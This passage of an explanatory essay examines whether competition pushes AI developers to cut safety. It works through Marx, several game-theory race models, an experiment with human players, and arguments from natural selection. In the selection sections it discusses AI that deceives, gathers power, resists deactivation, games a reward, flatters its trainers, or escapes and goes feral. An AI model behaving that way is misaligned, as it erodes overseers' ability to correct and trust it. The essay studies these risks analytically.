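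Peter Stillman points out that those who read Marx as a determinist disagree about what the determining factor is. Some say it is the forces of production, which are mainly technology, and others add the relations of production, meaning who owns what and who works for whom. Shaw, in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), both take the technological side, and Cohen's book is the most careful defence of it. Levine and Wright, in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, note that Cohen was reviving a claim that the liveliest Marxist writers had given up.

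Cohen claimed that the productive forces tend to grow throughout history because people face scarcity and use their intelligence to reduce it. In his view, an economic system lasts as long as it helps this growth and is replaced when it holds growth back. He explained the system by its effects, much as a biologist says that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. The biologist can add a mechanism, natural selection, but Cohen argued that people could reasonably have believed the statement about bones before Darwin, given enough evidence that animals suit their surroundings. He thought we could likewise accept the claim about economic systems before we know the mechanism behind it.

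In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster argued that functional explanation belongs in biology, where natural selection supplies the mechanism, and that Marxists should use game theory instead. He wanted explanations to show why people have the desires and beliefs they do, how they act on them, and how their actions add up to the result. The Marxist economist Ernest Mandel replied in *How To Make No Sense of Marx* (1989), where he denied that Marx was an individualist in method.

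Elster's demand is a good test, and the example of the manufacturer who doubles his output meets it. Each owner wants to stay in business, sees the price fall to 10d, and buys the machine. Everyone in the trade ends up working the new way for the old profit, which none of them set out to achieve. *Marx and methodological individualism* (Warren, 1995) quotes Elster praising Marx for this kind of explanation, which turned the old insight that history results from human action but not human design into a scientific method. The broader claim that economic systems rise and fall according to the needs of technology is harder to explain this way, because nobody has shown who replaces the systems, or why they would do so when technology needs it.

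The historian Robert Brenner made a different argument against the claim. After the Black Death, population fell across much of Europe, but serfdom declined in the west while lords in much of the east tightened it. Brenner explained the difference by the relative power of lords and peasants. In England many farmers became tenants who had to compete for leases and therefore cut their costs, while French peasants who held their land securely did not face this pressure. On his account, the competition that forces people to innovate results from particular property relations and can be absent for centuries.

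The political scientist Bruce Bimber denied that Marx was a technological determinist. He reserved the term for the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, and that technology brings it about. He argued that the driving force in Marx is human, since people produce to live and express themselves, and capitalists accumulate. Machines make this possible but do not drive it. Sean Sayers similarly complains that Cohen's Marxism is a mechanical materialism of the kind Marxists have traditionally criticised.

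In a letter of September 1890, Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, told Joseph Bloch that economics is "ultimately" decisive, but that calling it the only cause makes the theory meaningless. Politics, law, religion and tradition, he wrote, also shape events. He thought it would be pedantic to claim that economic necessity alone made Brandenburg, among the many small states of north Germany, a great power. He admitted that he and Marx were partly to blame for followers who exaggerated the role of economics. Four years later, Engels wrote to W. Borgius that "economic conditions" included the whole technique of production and transport. So Marx and Engels didn't draw the line between technology and economics that their readers have argued about since.

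Economic determinism is a better label for Marx's theory of competition than technological determinism, though it needs qualification. A machine that spread among competing capitalists would not have spread through a trade in which a guild fixed prices and methods.

### Predictions that failed

Marx predicted well how rivals would behave, and the Blackburn mills acted much as he would have expected. His predictions about whole societies were less accurate.

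According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marx predicted in the manuscripts for the third volume of Capital that the rate of profit would fall as machinery and materials took up more of each employer's spending. He expected this to help cause capitalism's downfall. The workshop example shows his reasoning. At first the employer spends 11s a day and makes a profit of 1s, a return of about 9 per cent. Once everyone has the new method, he spends 17s and still makes 1s, a return of about 6 per cent.

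But the same chapter also describes a force that pushes the other way. If workers' food and clothing get cheaper too, wages can fall, and Marx considers a fall from 5s to 3s. The employer then lays out 15s and makes 3s, a return of 20 per cent. The downfall hasn't happened, and we can't tell from the structure alone whether the rate of profit will rise or fall, because that depends on the numbers.

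Marx also expected railways to dissolve the caste system in India, a standard example in reference articles such as *Technological determinism*. India built the railways, but caste survived. Part of the explanation may be that a mill-owner who uses the railway and hires by caste need not lose customers to one who ignores caste, so competition doesn't push him to change.

Cohen's version predicts that societies replace economic systems that hold back production. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the evidence patchy at best, because some stagnant systems lasted a very long time. It also describes a problem with the obvious mechanism, Darwinian selection, in which people try out economic arrangements and the productive ones survive. Such selection depends on accidents and doesn't allow long-range forecasts, but Marx wanted to predict the arrival of communism.

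The successful prediction covers a short chain of events, in which a price falls and an owner loses money and reacts. The failed ones cover long chains, where opposing effects can cancel out and people have time to change the rules. Engels's letter is consistent with this. He thought that history emerges from a clash of many wills as "something that no one willed", but that each will contributes to the result.

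### Marx's argument and the race premise

The race premise has a similar form, though most people who hold it share neither Marx's economics nor his politics. You don't have to be a Marxist to believe that rivals copy a cheaper method, and the 1720 pamphlet appeared almost a century before Marx was born.

The payoff in Marx's workshop is immediate and visible, since the capitalist ends the day with 3 shillings instead of 1. An AI company that skips a test saves some weeks but may later face failures and lose customers. Long factory hours are a closer comparison than new machines, because the employer gains from them by shifting harm onto somebody else.

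Marx's support for the displacement premise comes from trades in which many sellers offer nearly the same product. If one pottery among dozens sends its children home early, the others can easily fill its orders, and almost as many children work late as before. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so one that held back would remove a larger share of the supply.

The no-coordination premise requires both private agreements and law to fail. Marx thinks that private agreements among competitors break down, but he documents at length how the law eventually succeeded in restraining them.

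The close-rival premise almost certainly held for the potters, who worked in the same district and sold to the same customers. They were also subject to the same Parliament. The United States and China compete without a shared legislature, so Marx's example is much less reassuring in their case.

The two arguments also differ about the cause. Many who accept the race premise think that the AI companies would slow down if their rivals did, which makes competition itself the problem. Marx thought that competition only enforces a drive that comes from private ownership, so he would have expected a single AI monopoly to keep looking for ways to save on labour and precautions. If competition is the problem, the remedy is an agreement among the companies to slow down. On Marx's view it is a change of ownership, and the Factory Acts fall somewhere between the two.

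The Factory Acts, the first of which passed in 1802, took half a century to work. Employers found loopholes and Parliament closed them, one after another. The delay harmed the health of workers and children and killed some of them, but Parliament could always try again. People who fear a catastrophe from AI doubt that governments would have fifty years or a second try.

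## When rivals are forced to cut safety, and when they are not: the game-theory models

Whether competition forces AI companies to cut safety depends on what each company stands to gain and lose. In Marx's example, a manufacturer who kept the old method lost a shilling a day, so he had to change. If the new method had regularly burned down workshops, he might have kept the old one. We can work out when companies are forced to cut safety using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

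### Two developers, three games

Suppose two AI developers are each about to release a system and can be careful or careless. If both are careful, each earns 5. A careless developer ships sooner, so against a careful rival it earns 7 and the rival earns 0. If both are careless, neither gets ahead and each earns 5. But a careless system may cause an accident that hurts the whole industry, for instance by frightening customers away, so each careless developer also lowers both developers' expected earnings by E.

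Start with a small harm, E = 1. Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

| E = 1 | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | −1, 6 |
| **A careless** | 6, −1 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 by being careless and 5 by being careful. If B is careless, A gets 3 by being careless and −1 by being careful. So A does better by being careless whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with 3 each, although both would have got 5 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful doesn't help, because each developer gains by breaking its promise.

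Now let the expected harm rise to 3.

| E = 3 | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | −3, 4 |
| **A careless** | 4, −3 | −1, −1 |

A now prefers to be careful if B is careful (5 against 4), but still prefers to be careless if B is careless (−1 against −3). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone: both are careful, or both are careless. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. A should be careful only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. A developer that wrongly believes its rival is careless will therefore be careless too. But a promise to be careful can work in this game, because a developer that believes its rival's promise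 has no reason to break its own.

With E = 6, the problem disappears.

| E = 6 | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | −6, 1 |
| **A careless** | 1, −6 | −7, −7 |

Being careful is now best whatever the rival does (5 against 1, and −6 against −7).

The competition is the same in all three tables, with the same two developers and the same prize for the faster one. Carelessness raises a developer's payoff by 2 against a careful rival (from 5 to 7) and by 5 against a careless one (from 0 to 5), and lowers it by E in both cases. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma when E is below 2, a stag hunt when E is between 2 and 5, and no dilemma when E is above 5. The harm from the rival's carelessness doesn't affect A's choice, because A suffers it whatever A does.

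Writers on AI often pick a game without settling the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma between two economies by scoring each on its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety doesn't count towards the score, so an economy can only lose points by slowing down for safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma model to people who want their country to race. It disputes that the model applies, because racing raises several risks and makes opponents more likely to race too.

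### Fines and liability

A government can change which game developers are playing. For example, with E = 1 again, a regulator could fine each careless developer 2.

| E = 1, fine of 2 | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | −1, 4 |
| **A careless** | 4, −1 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which taking care is a developer's best choice if it trusts its rival to do the same. A fine of 5 would make care the best choice whatever the rival did. The effect depends on the fine a developer expects to pay, so a fine of 20 with a one-in-ten chance of detection has the same effect as a certain fine of 2.

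Liability works similarly, by counting harm to outsiders in the developer's payoffs. Suppose each careless developer also does expected harm of 4.5 to strangers. If courts made the developer pay for all of it, carelessness would cost 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, enough to make care the best choice.

If a fine of 5 applies to A but not to B, which operates somewhere else, A will be careful and B careless. A then gets −1 and B gets 6, whereas without the fine each would have got 3. The public is safer with one careless developer than with two, but A has a strong reason to oppose the fine, or to ask for one that also covers B. The Staffordshire potters similarly asked for a law that would bind the whole trade.

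### More teams, more hostility, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses any level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.

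The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, and a higher μ means that skill matters more compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if μ is 1 but not if μ is 10.

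Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if μ is at least *en*. With μ = 1, maximum enmity and two teams, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent.

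Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everybody's. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
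| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more hostility make disaster more likely. Less obviously, information can too, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows. A close race is therefore dangerous, but a leader far enough ahead takes every precaution.

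However, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team rarely beats many others. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. When hostility is low and skill matters little, making every team's capability public can also be safer than each team knowing only its own.

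These results follow from the winning rule, *c* − *s*, under which dropping precautions always raises a team's score. Teams would have less reason to skimp on safety, or none, if safety work also made a system more capable or if the team with the more reliable product won the race. Even under this rule, hostile teams can race and still take every precaution if skill matters enough, as the zeros in the table show. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking gains little, building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

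### Five ways to make cooperation pay

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) how AI companies could get out of such a race. They started from the premise that customers, courts and regulators already give companies reasons to make safe products. They defined cooperation as each company keeping up an acceptable level of spending on safety, while remaining free to compete over everything else.

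In their model, a company cooperates when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *p* is the chance, as the company sees it, that its rival will cooperate. The four payoffs are for cooperating together (*a*), cooperating alone (*b*), cheating a cooperative rival (*c*) and cheating together (*d*). In the table with E = 3 they are 5, −3, 4 and −1.

The formula gives five ways to encourage cooperation. Companies can trust each other more (higher *p*), gain more from cooperating together (higher *a*), lose less from cooperating alone (higher *b*), or gain less from cheating, whether the rival cooperates (lower *c*) or also cheats (lower *d*). For instance, if loyal customers cut the careful developer's loss from −3 to −2, the chance it must assign to its rival being careful falls from two-thirds to a half.

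Differences of opinion about risk make cooperation harder. A developer that thinks E is 6 will be careful and lose its market to a rival that thinks E is 1 and is careless. Liability has limits too. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters.

In other ways the tables are too pessimistic. A real race lasts many rounds, and if a company cheats this year, its rivals may retaliate next year. Askell and colleagues therefore think that single-round games make cooperation look harder than it is. They add that very rapid progress could turn the race back into something like a single round, with courts and regulators too slow to respond. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that automated AI research could bring progress this rapid.

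Their pessimistic cases depend on a first-mover advantage, which they acknowledge may not exist. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and know more about what customers want, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh the benefit of being first. Without a first-mover advantage, a careful developer would keep its payoff of 5 against a careless rival, and being careful would be the better choice however small E was.

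They also assume that the companies would like their systems to be safer than competition allows, and believe this is true of many companies. They note that some collective-action problems between companies are good for the public. In a price war, for example, each company would rather that everyone kept prices up, but customers benefit from the lower prices.

### When the size of the catastrophe makes no difference

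In the worked example, a large enough E makes developers careful. In David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, even an enormous shared catastrophe does not make them careful, because it cancels out of the decision in his model.

In Tan's model, the first player to deploy AGI pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

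- leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − π)*D*

Let *V* be 60, π one-half, *D* 100 and *I* 10. The leader expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30 and the follower expects −50. Both expect to lose, but the leader loses 20 less, so each wants to lead. If the catastrophe is ten times worse (*D* = 1,000), the leader expects −480 and the follower −500, so the difference is still 20. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which players deploy despite an expected loss. Here it runs from 20 to 120 when *D* is 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when *D* is 1,000.

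Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't strike first survives as long as its enemy doesn't strike either, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In his AGI race, waiting offers no protection, because he treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Tan says that in a model Abraham, Kavner and Moon built for RAND, an American research organisation, players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, much as E = 3 turned the worked example into a stag hunt.

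The result depends heavily on what the rival does if a player waits. Suppose the rival might also hold back, in which case nobody deploys and both players get 0. With *D* at 100, a player should wait if the chance of this is above 40 per cent, because its expected loss from waiting is then less than the 30 it expects to lose by deploying. With *D* at 1,000, it should wait if the chance is above 4 per cent. So if there is a real chance of mutual restraint, a worse catastrophe makes waiting more attractive.

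Tan also considers developers who think their own system is safer than their rival's. If a developer gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 per cent, its advantage from leading rises from 20 to 30 when *D* is 100, and to 120 when *D* is 1,000. Among developers who believe this, those most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to race. Two rivals may each sincerely believe their own system is safer, though at most one of them can be right.

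Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race, since it would only raise people's estimate of *D*. He would change the payoffs instead. If the winner had to share the prize equally, nobody would gain by being first. A liability of 2*D* would fall on the leader alone, so it wouldn't cancel. It would stop deployment until the expected benefit to both players together was positive. In the example with *D* at 100, the prize would have to exceed 220 instead of 20. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still help. Because nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe, the developer would have to post it in advance and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate.

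He also expects monitoring to calm the race while rivals are far from finishing, but to set off a sprint once one is close. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that knowing a rival's capability can be dangerous.

### People playing the race for money

The models describe players who calculate, but people may behave differently. In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tested what people do. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

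In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player also earned 1 point in that round if both chose Safe, or 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, there was a 20 per cent chance after each round that the race would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and this was more likely the more often the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

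The table shows the expected points for players who make the same choice in every round, calculated with the researchers' formulas, and the share of participants' choices that were Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum setback risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 109 and 5 | 61 each | 64% |
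| 60% | 59 each | 49 and 5 | 27 each | 56% |
| 90% | 59 each | 12 and 5 | 7 each | 56% |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, each player does best by matching the rival's choice, so the game is a stag hunt. Real players can mix Safe and Unsafe choices. Always playing Safe is then never stable, because a rival can choose Unsafe once and win by half a step at very little risk.

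The participants responded much less to the payoffs than the theory suggests. The researchers predicted in advance that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that their general taste for risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. In the researchers' simulation, where players copy successful strategies, almost no one chooses Unsafe at 90 per cent when payoffs strongly influence copying. The simulation fitted the data best when payoffs influenced copying only weakly.

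The finding in the title is fragile, and it comes from analyses that the researchers devised after seeing these results. In one of their two full statistical models, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.048). In the other, it was not significant (p = 0.113). The finding also applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates weakly suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

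The rival's last move was a much better predictor. When the race was about level and a player had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Even this is only a correlation, since each move depends on everything before it.

The experiment can't show whether competition makes people less safe, because everyone had a rival and no comparison group played alone. The players couldn't talk or sign an agreement, and they had no customers or regulators. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so the loser was safe from disaster, unlike the follower in Tan's model. The participants, 44 per cent of them South African, played for a few pounds in a task of about 20 minutes, whereas a company's decisions pass through managers, lawyers and a board. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models played the same game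 and adopted more extreme policies than people did.

The copying is the result most likely to carry over to companies, because people in many other repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments also tend to do what the other player did last. Players in this experiment copied unsafe choices, but they were also more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had played Safe. A company's restraint might spread in the same way, but only if its rivals could see it, as the players could see each other's choices after every round.

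## Natural-selection arguments that competition favours autonomous AI over humans

In most of the game-theory models, companies cut safety because they calculate that they will benefit. In arguments from natural selection, careless habits can take over an industry without anyone making that calculation, if careful companies shrink and newcomers imitate those that remain.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known argument of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He concluded that the most influential future AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers try to prevent it.

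### Hendrycks's argument

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection. They don't mention genes, so they can apply to languages, car designs or computer programs. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three.

1. Variation: individuals differ. Many AI systems already exist, and armies, companies and private users adapt them to different purposes.
2. Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones. Even when they train a system from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before.
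3. Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others. People copy accurate and cheap systems more often. They also tend to keep a system that has become part of their daily operations, because switching it off would be a nuisance.

Suppose companies run 100 AI purchasing agents. Ninety ask a manager before spending money and ten don't. Each year the companies replace every agent that asks with 1.5 copies on average, and every agent that doesn't with 3, because agents that don't ask finish sooner. After five years, 78 per cent of the agents spend money without asking, even though no individual agent has changed its behaviour.

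Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for such changes:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for an agent that doesn't ask and 0 for one that does, *w* is the number of copies people make of it, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between an agent and its copies. The first term measures selection. In the first year of the example it is 0.135/1.65, or about 8 percentage points, so the share of agents that don't ask rises from 10 to 18 per cent. The second term is zero because the copies are exact. If engineers retrain half of the new copies of agents that don't ask so that they ask first, the second term is about −9 points. The share then falls from 10 to 9 per cent, although companies still copy agents that don't ask twice as often as those that do.

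Hendrycks next argues that competition rewards whoever hands work to AI. A clothing company that insisted on hand looms would lose to its industrial rivals, and he expects the same of companies that keep people in jobs AI does better. He also imagines a war in which commanders expect a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, but certain defeat if they don't and the enemy does. He thinks rational leaders may accept the risk.

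Most of the pressure to use autonomous weapons in this example comes from the certainty of defeat without them. Even if the weapons guaranteed victory, using them would make sense only if losing control were less than ten times as bad as losing the war. If forgoing them raised the chance of defeat by only 20 percentage points, losing control would have to be less than twice as bad. The example therefore assumes a very strong form of the displacement premise.

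In the last step, Hendrycks argues that selection favours selfish traits. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of people, whether or not the AI intends this. Male lions often kill other males' cubs, and a lion that cared for all cubs would leave fewer offspring. Similarly, an AI that deceives people, gathers power or resists deactivation may outlast one that doesn't.

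Hendrycks doubts that two mechanisms that lead animals to help each other would protect people from AI. Vampire bats give blood to hungry members of their group, who may return the favour, but AIs far more capable than us would gain little from our favours. Gazelles warn their relatives about lions, but we are more closely related to cows than to AIs.

Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people develop a more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to interpret. Hendrycks also counts an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless. A system can therefore be selfish by his definition while doing exactly what its owner asked.

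As evidence that competition is already eroding safety, he compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with later systems. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas today's systems learn for themselves and their developers can't fully explain what they do. Competition probably sped up this change, but a developer without rivals would also have wanted a system that could do more than play chess.

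Hendrycks thinks some natural selection among AIs is certain, but its strength is not. He expects it to be strong if AIs change quickly, if there are many different ones, or if competition between companies or countries is intense. He urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure. His pessimism therefore also depends on the premise that they will not coordinate.

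### Selection among AIs and selection among companies

Hendrycks combines two processes that can diverge. In one, AI systems multiply or disappear depending on which ones people or other AIs copy. In the other, companies and armies grow or shrink, depending partly on how much they delegate to AI.

Suppose two haulage companies use the same obedient scheduling program. One has a dispatcher approve every route, while the other lets the program book the lorries itself and charges less. If customers move to the cheaper company, more freight travels without human approval, although the program has not changed. Selection can also act on the AIs themselves. A chatbot that flatters its users may displace a more honest one without any company going out of business.

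A critic who shows that selection won't make AIs selfish has therefore not shown that companies will keep people in charge of them.

### Breeding and domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will make AIs selfish. They treat the conditions as a minimum that a process can meet while having little in common with evolution in the wild. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, depending on factors such as how faithfully a population reproduces and how smoothly success varies with small changes in traits. Empires, which grow at each other's expense but have no clear offspring, are a marginal case.

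AI development differs from typical biological evolution in several ways. Engineers often make large changes or design a system afresh, whereas natural selection mostly works on small variations. Developers also borrow from their competitors, so an AI system can inherit features from several lineages. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to a further difference, which is that people with some foresight choose which systems to develop and release.

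They compare this with breeding. Dogs vary, inherit traits, and differ in how many offspring they leave, so they meet Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do. But breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and often kill dogs that attack people. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates, whereas AI systems are fully domesticated for now, because people develop each new model. For example, GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

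Whether domesticated AI is safe depends on what its breeders select for. Breeders selected some fighting dogs for aggression, and an army that chose its most lethal AI systems would likewise be breeding them for lethality.

Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. He argued that competing developers don't choose freely, because they select whatever keeps them competitive, so he saw little point in distinguishing their choices from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that the selection criteria matter, whatever the process is called. Hendrycks uses a definition that includes dog breeding to establish that selection occurs, but then predicts traits typical of selection without a breeder.

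Ruthless competition among sellers can reward docile products if buyers prefer them. Boudry (2025) writes that companies hurry to fix chatbots that encourage suicide or tell journalists to leave their spouses, and that some users now complain that chatbots are too bland. He thinks even hostile states would want powerful AI that obeyed them, since a weapon that turned on them would be useless. He also cites airlines as an example of competition making a dangerous technology safer.

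Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that people can't breed what they don't understand. They answer that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, but the selection still wasn't blind. Another objection is that an intelligent AI might recognise what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so natural selection would not have caused its selfishness. They accept that deceptive AI could still cause a catastrophe by another route.

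Their reply is convincing about the drive for dominance that Hendrycks predicts, but less so about selfishness in his broad sense. A buyer may want a system that replaces staff and not mind that it would be hard to remove later. Breeders can also select only for what they can observe. Hendrycks points out that when people try to reward an AI for being right, they reward it for giving answers they believe are right. If an AI knows more than its trainers, this can favour flattery over honesty even though every trainer wants honesty.

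### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a related objection in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans*. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of formal models, so someone who puts the probability of doom above 80 per cent, as he says Hendrycks does, should present one. He wanted the model to include the simple facts that people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least at first, and that they can use contracts that reward an AI for results, as employers do with workers whose effort is hard to observe.

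In the purchasing-agent example, the result depends heavily on the first of these. If companies preferred agents that ask, and made 3 copies a year of each of those and 1.5 of each of the others, the agents that don't ask would fall from 10 per cent to about a third of 1 per cent in five years. Lewontin's conditions would hold whichever kind companies preferred. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect that companies will copy the less obedient agents more often, but he doesn't estimate how much more.

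Cowen also complains that Hendrycks discusses incentives mainly through a dog that pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for rescuing them, and a story, which Cowen thinks is probably false, about people breeding cobras to collect a bounty. Hendrycks has a better example, in which researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets. Its boat went in circles hitting the same three targets, crashed into other boats and caught fire, but still got a high score. Contracts with an AI can go wrong in the same way, so an economic model of such contracts would need to include the cost of checking the results.

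### AI that has gone feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, which they call AI "going feral". If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, selection would favour those best at surviving, and these might resist attempts to switch them off. For this to happen after an escape from a lab, such as the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, the escaped systems would still have to keep making copies, with differences between them, faster than people could delete them.

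Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry have since written a paper on evolvable AI, which Boudry discusses in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). They distinguish scenarios in which people control reproduction from those in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. They warn that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence, because viruses and bacteria evade us without being intelligent. Boudry agrees that the danger deserves more attention but thinks it is further off than they suggest.

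Boudry and Friederich also doubt that superintelligent AIs would leave their own development to blind selection. The AIs would probably plan it, as people plan the breeding of livestock. Planning removes the Darwinian reason to expect selfishness, but the AIs would be doing it instead of people.

### Companies that no longer need people

Selection among companies could disempower people even if every AI system were docile. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In one of his stories, companies adopt AI management assistants, and those closest to full automation negotiate and deliver faster. They trade more and more with one another, until companies in mining, construction and electricity form a self-sufficient network. The network keeps expanding production and uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, though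 no single person or machine is responsible.

Critch calls such patterns robust agent-agnostic processes, which continue in much the same way whoever carries out each part. Replacing one reckless chief executive would make little difference, because another company would take over the role.

Readers who commented on the story asked why this would happen if each company's AI served its shareholders, who need food and air. A fully automated company could trade in the web, earn the same profits and spend some of them on people. This needn't slow its growth much. Suppose two companies earn 10 per cent a year on their capital, and the first reinvests everything while the second pays 1 per cent of its profits to people. After 50 years, the second company would be between 4 and 5 per cent smaller than the first.

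Critch answered that boards would lose control before they could spend the profits. In his story, directors at first meet regularly with the AI chief executive to check its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so they tell the AI to carry on without them, though they wish every other board would stop doing the same. The AI follows its instructions throughout. Whether a company can keep people in charge and still compete therefore depends on what those people do. Paying them from the profits slows growth slightly, but waiting for their approval could lose the company most of its business if its rivals decide in seconds.

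*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to governments and culture. It claims that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they need human participation. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending about 70 per cent of output. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and have often educated them and extended their rights in return. If AI does the work, a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

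They list several pressures towards this outcome besides speed. Companies can copy an AI worker but must train each human one. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but face few such costs for AI. Students and firms also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes replacement more likely. The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people are rich but decide little, or absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI companies outbid them.

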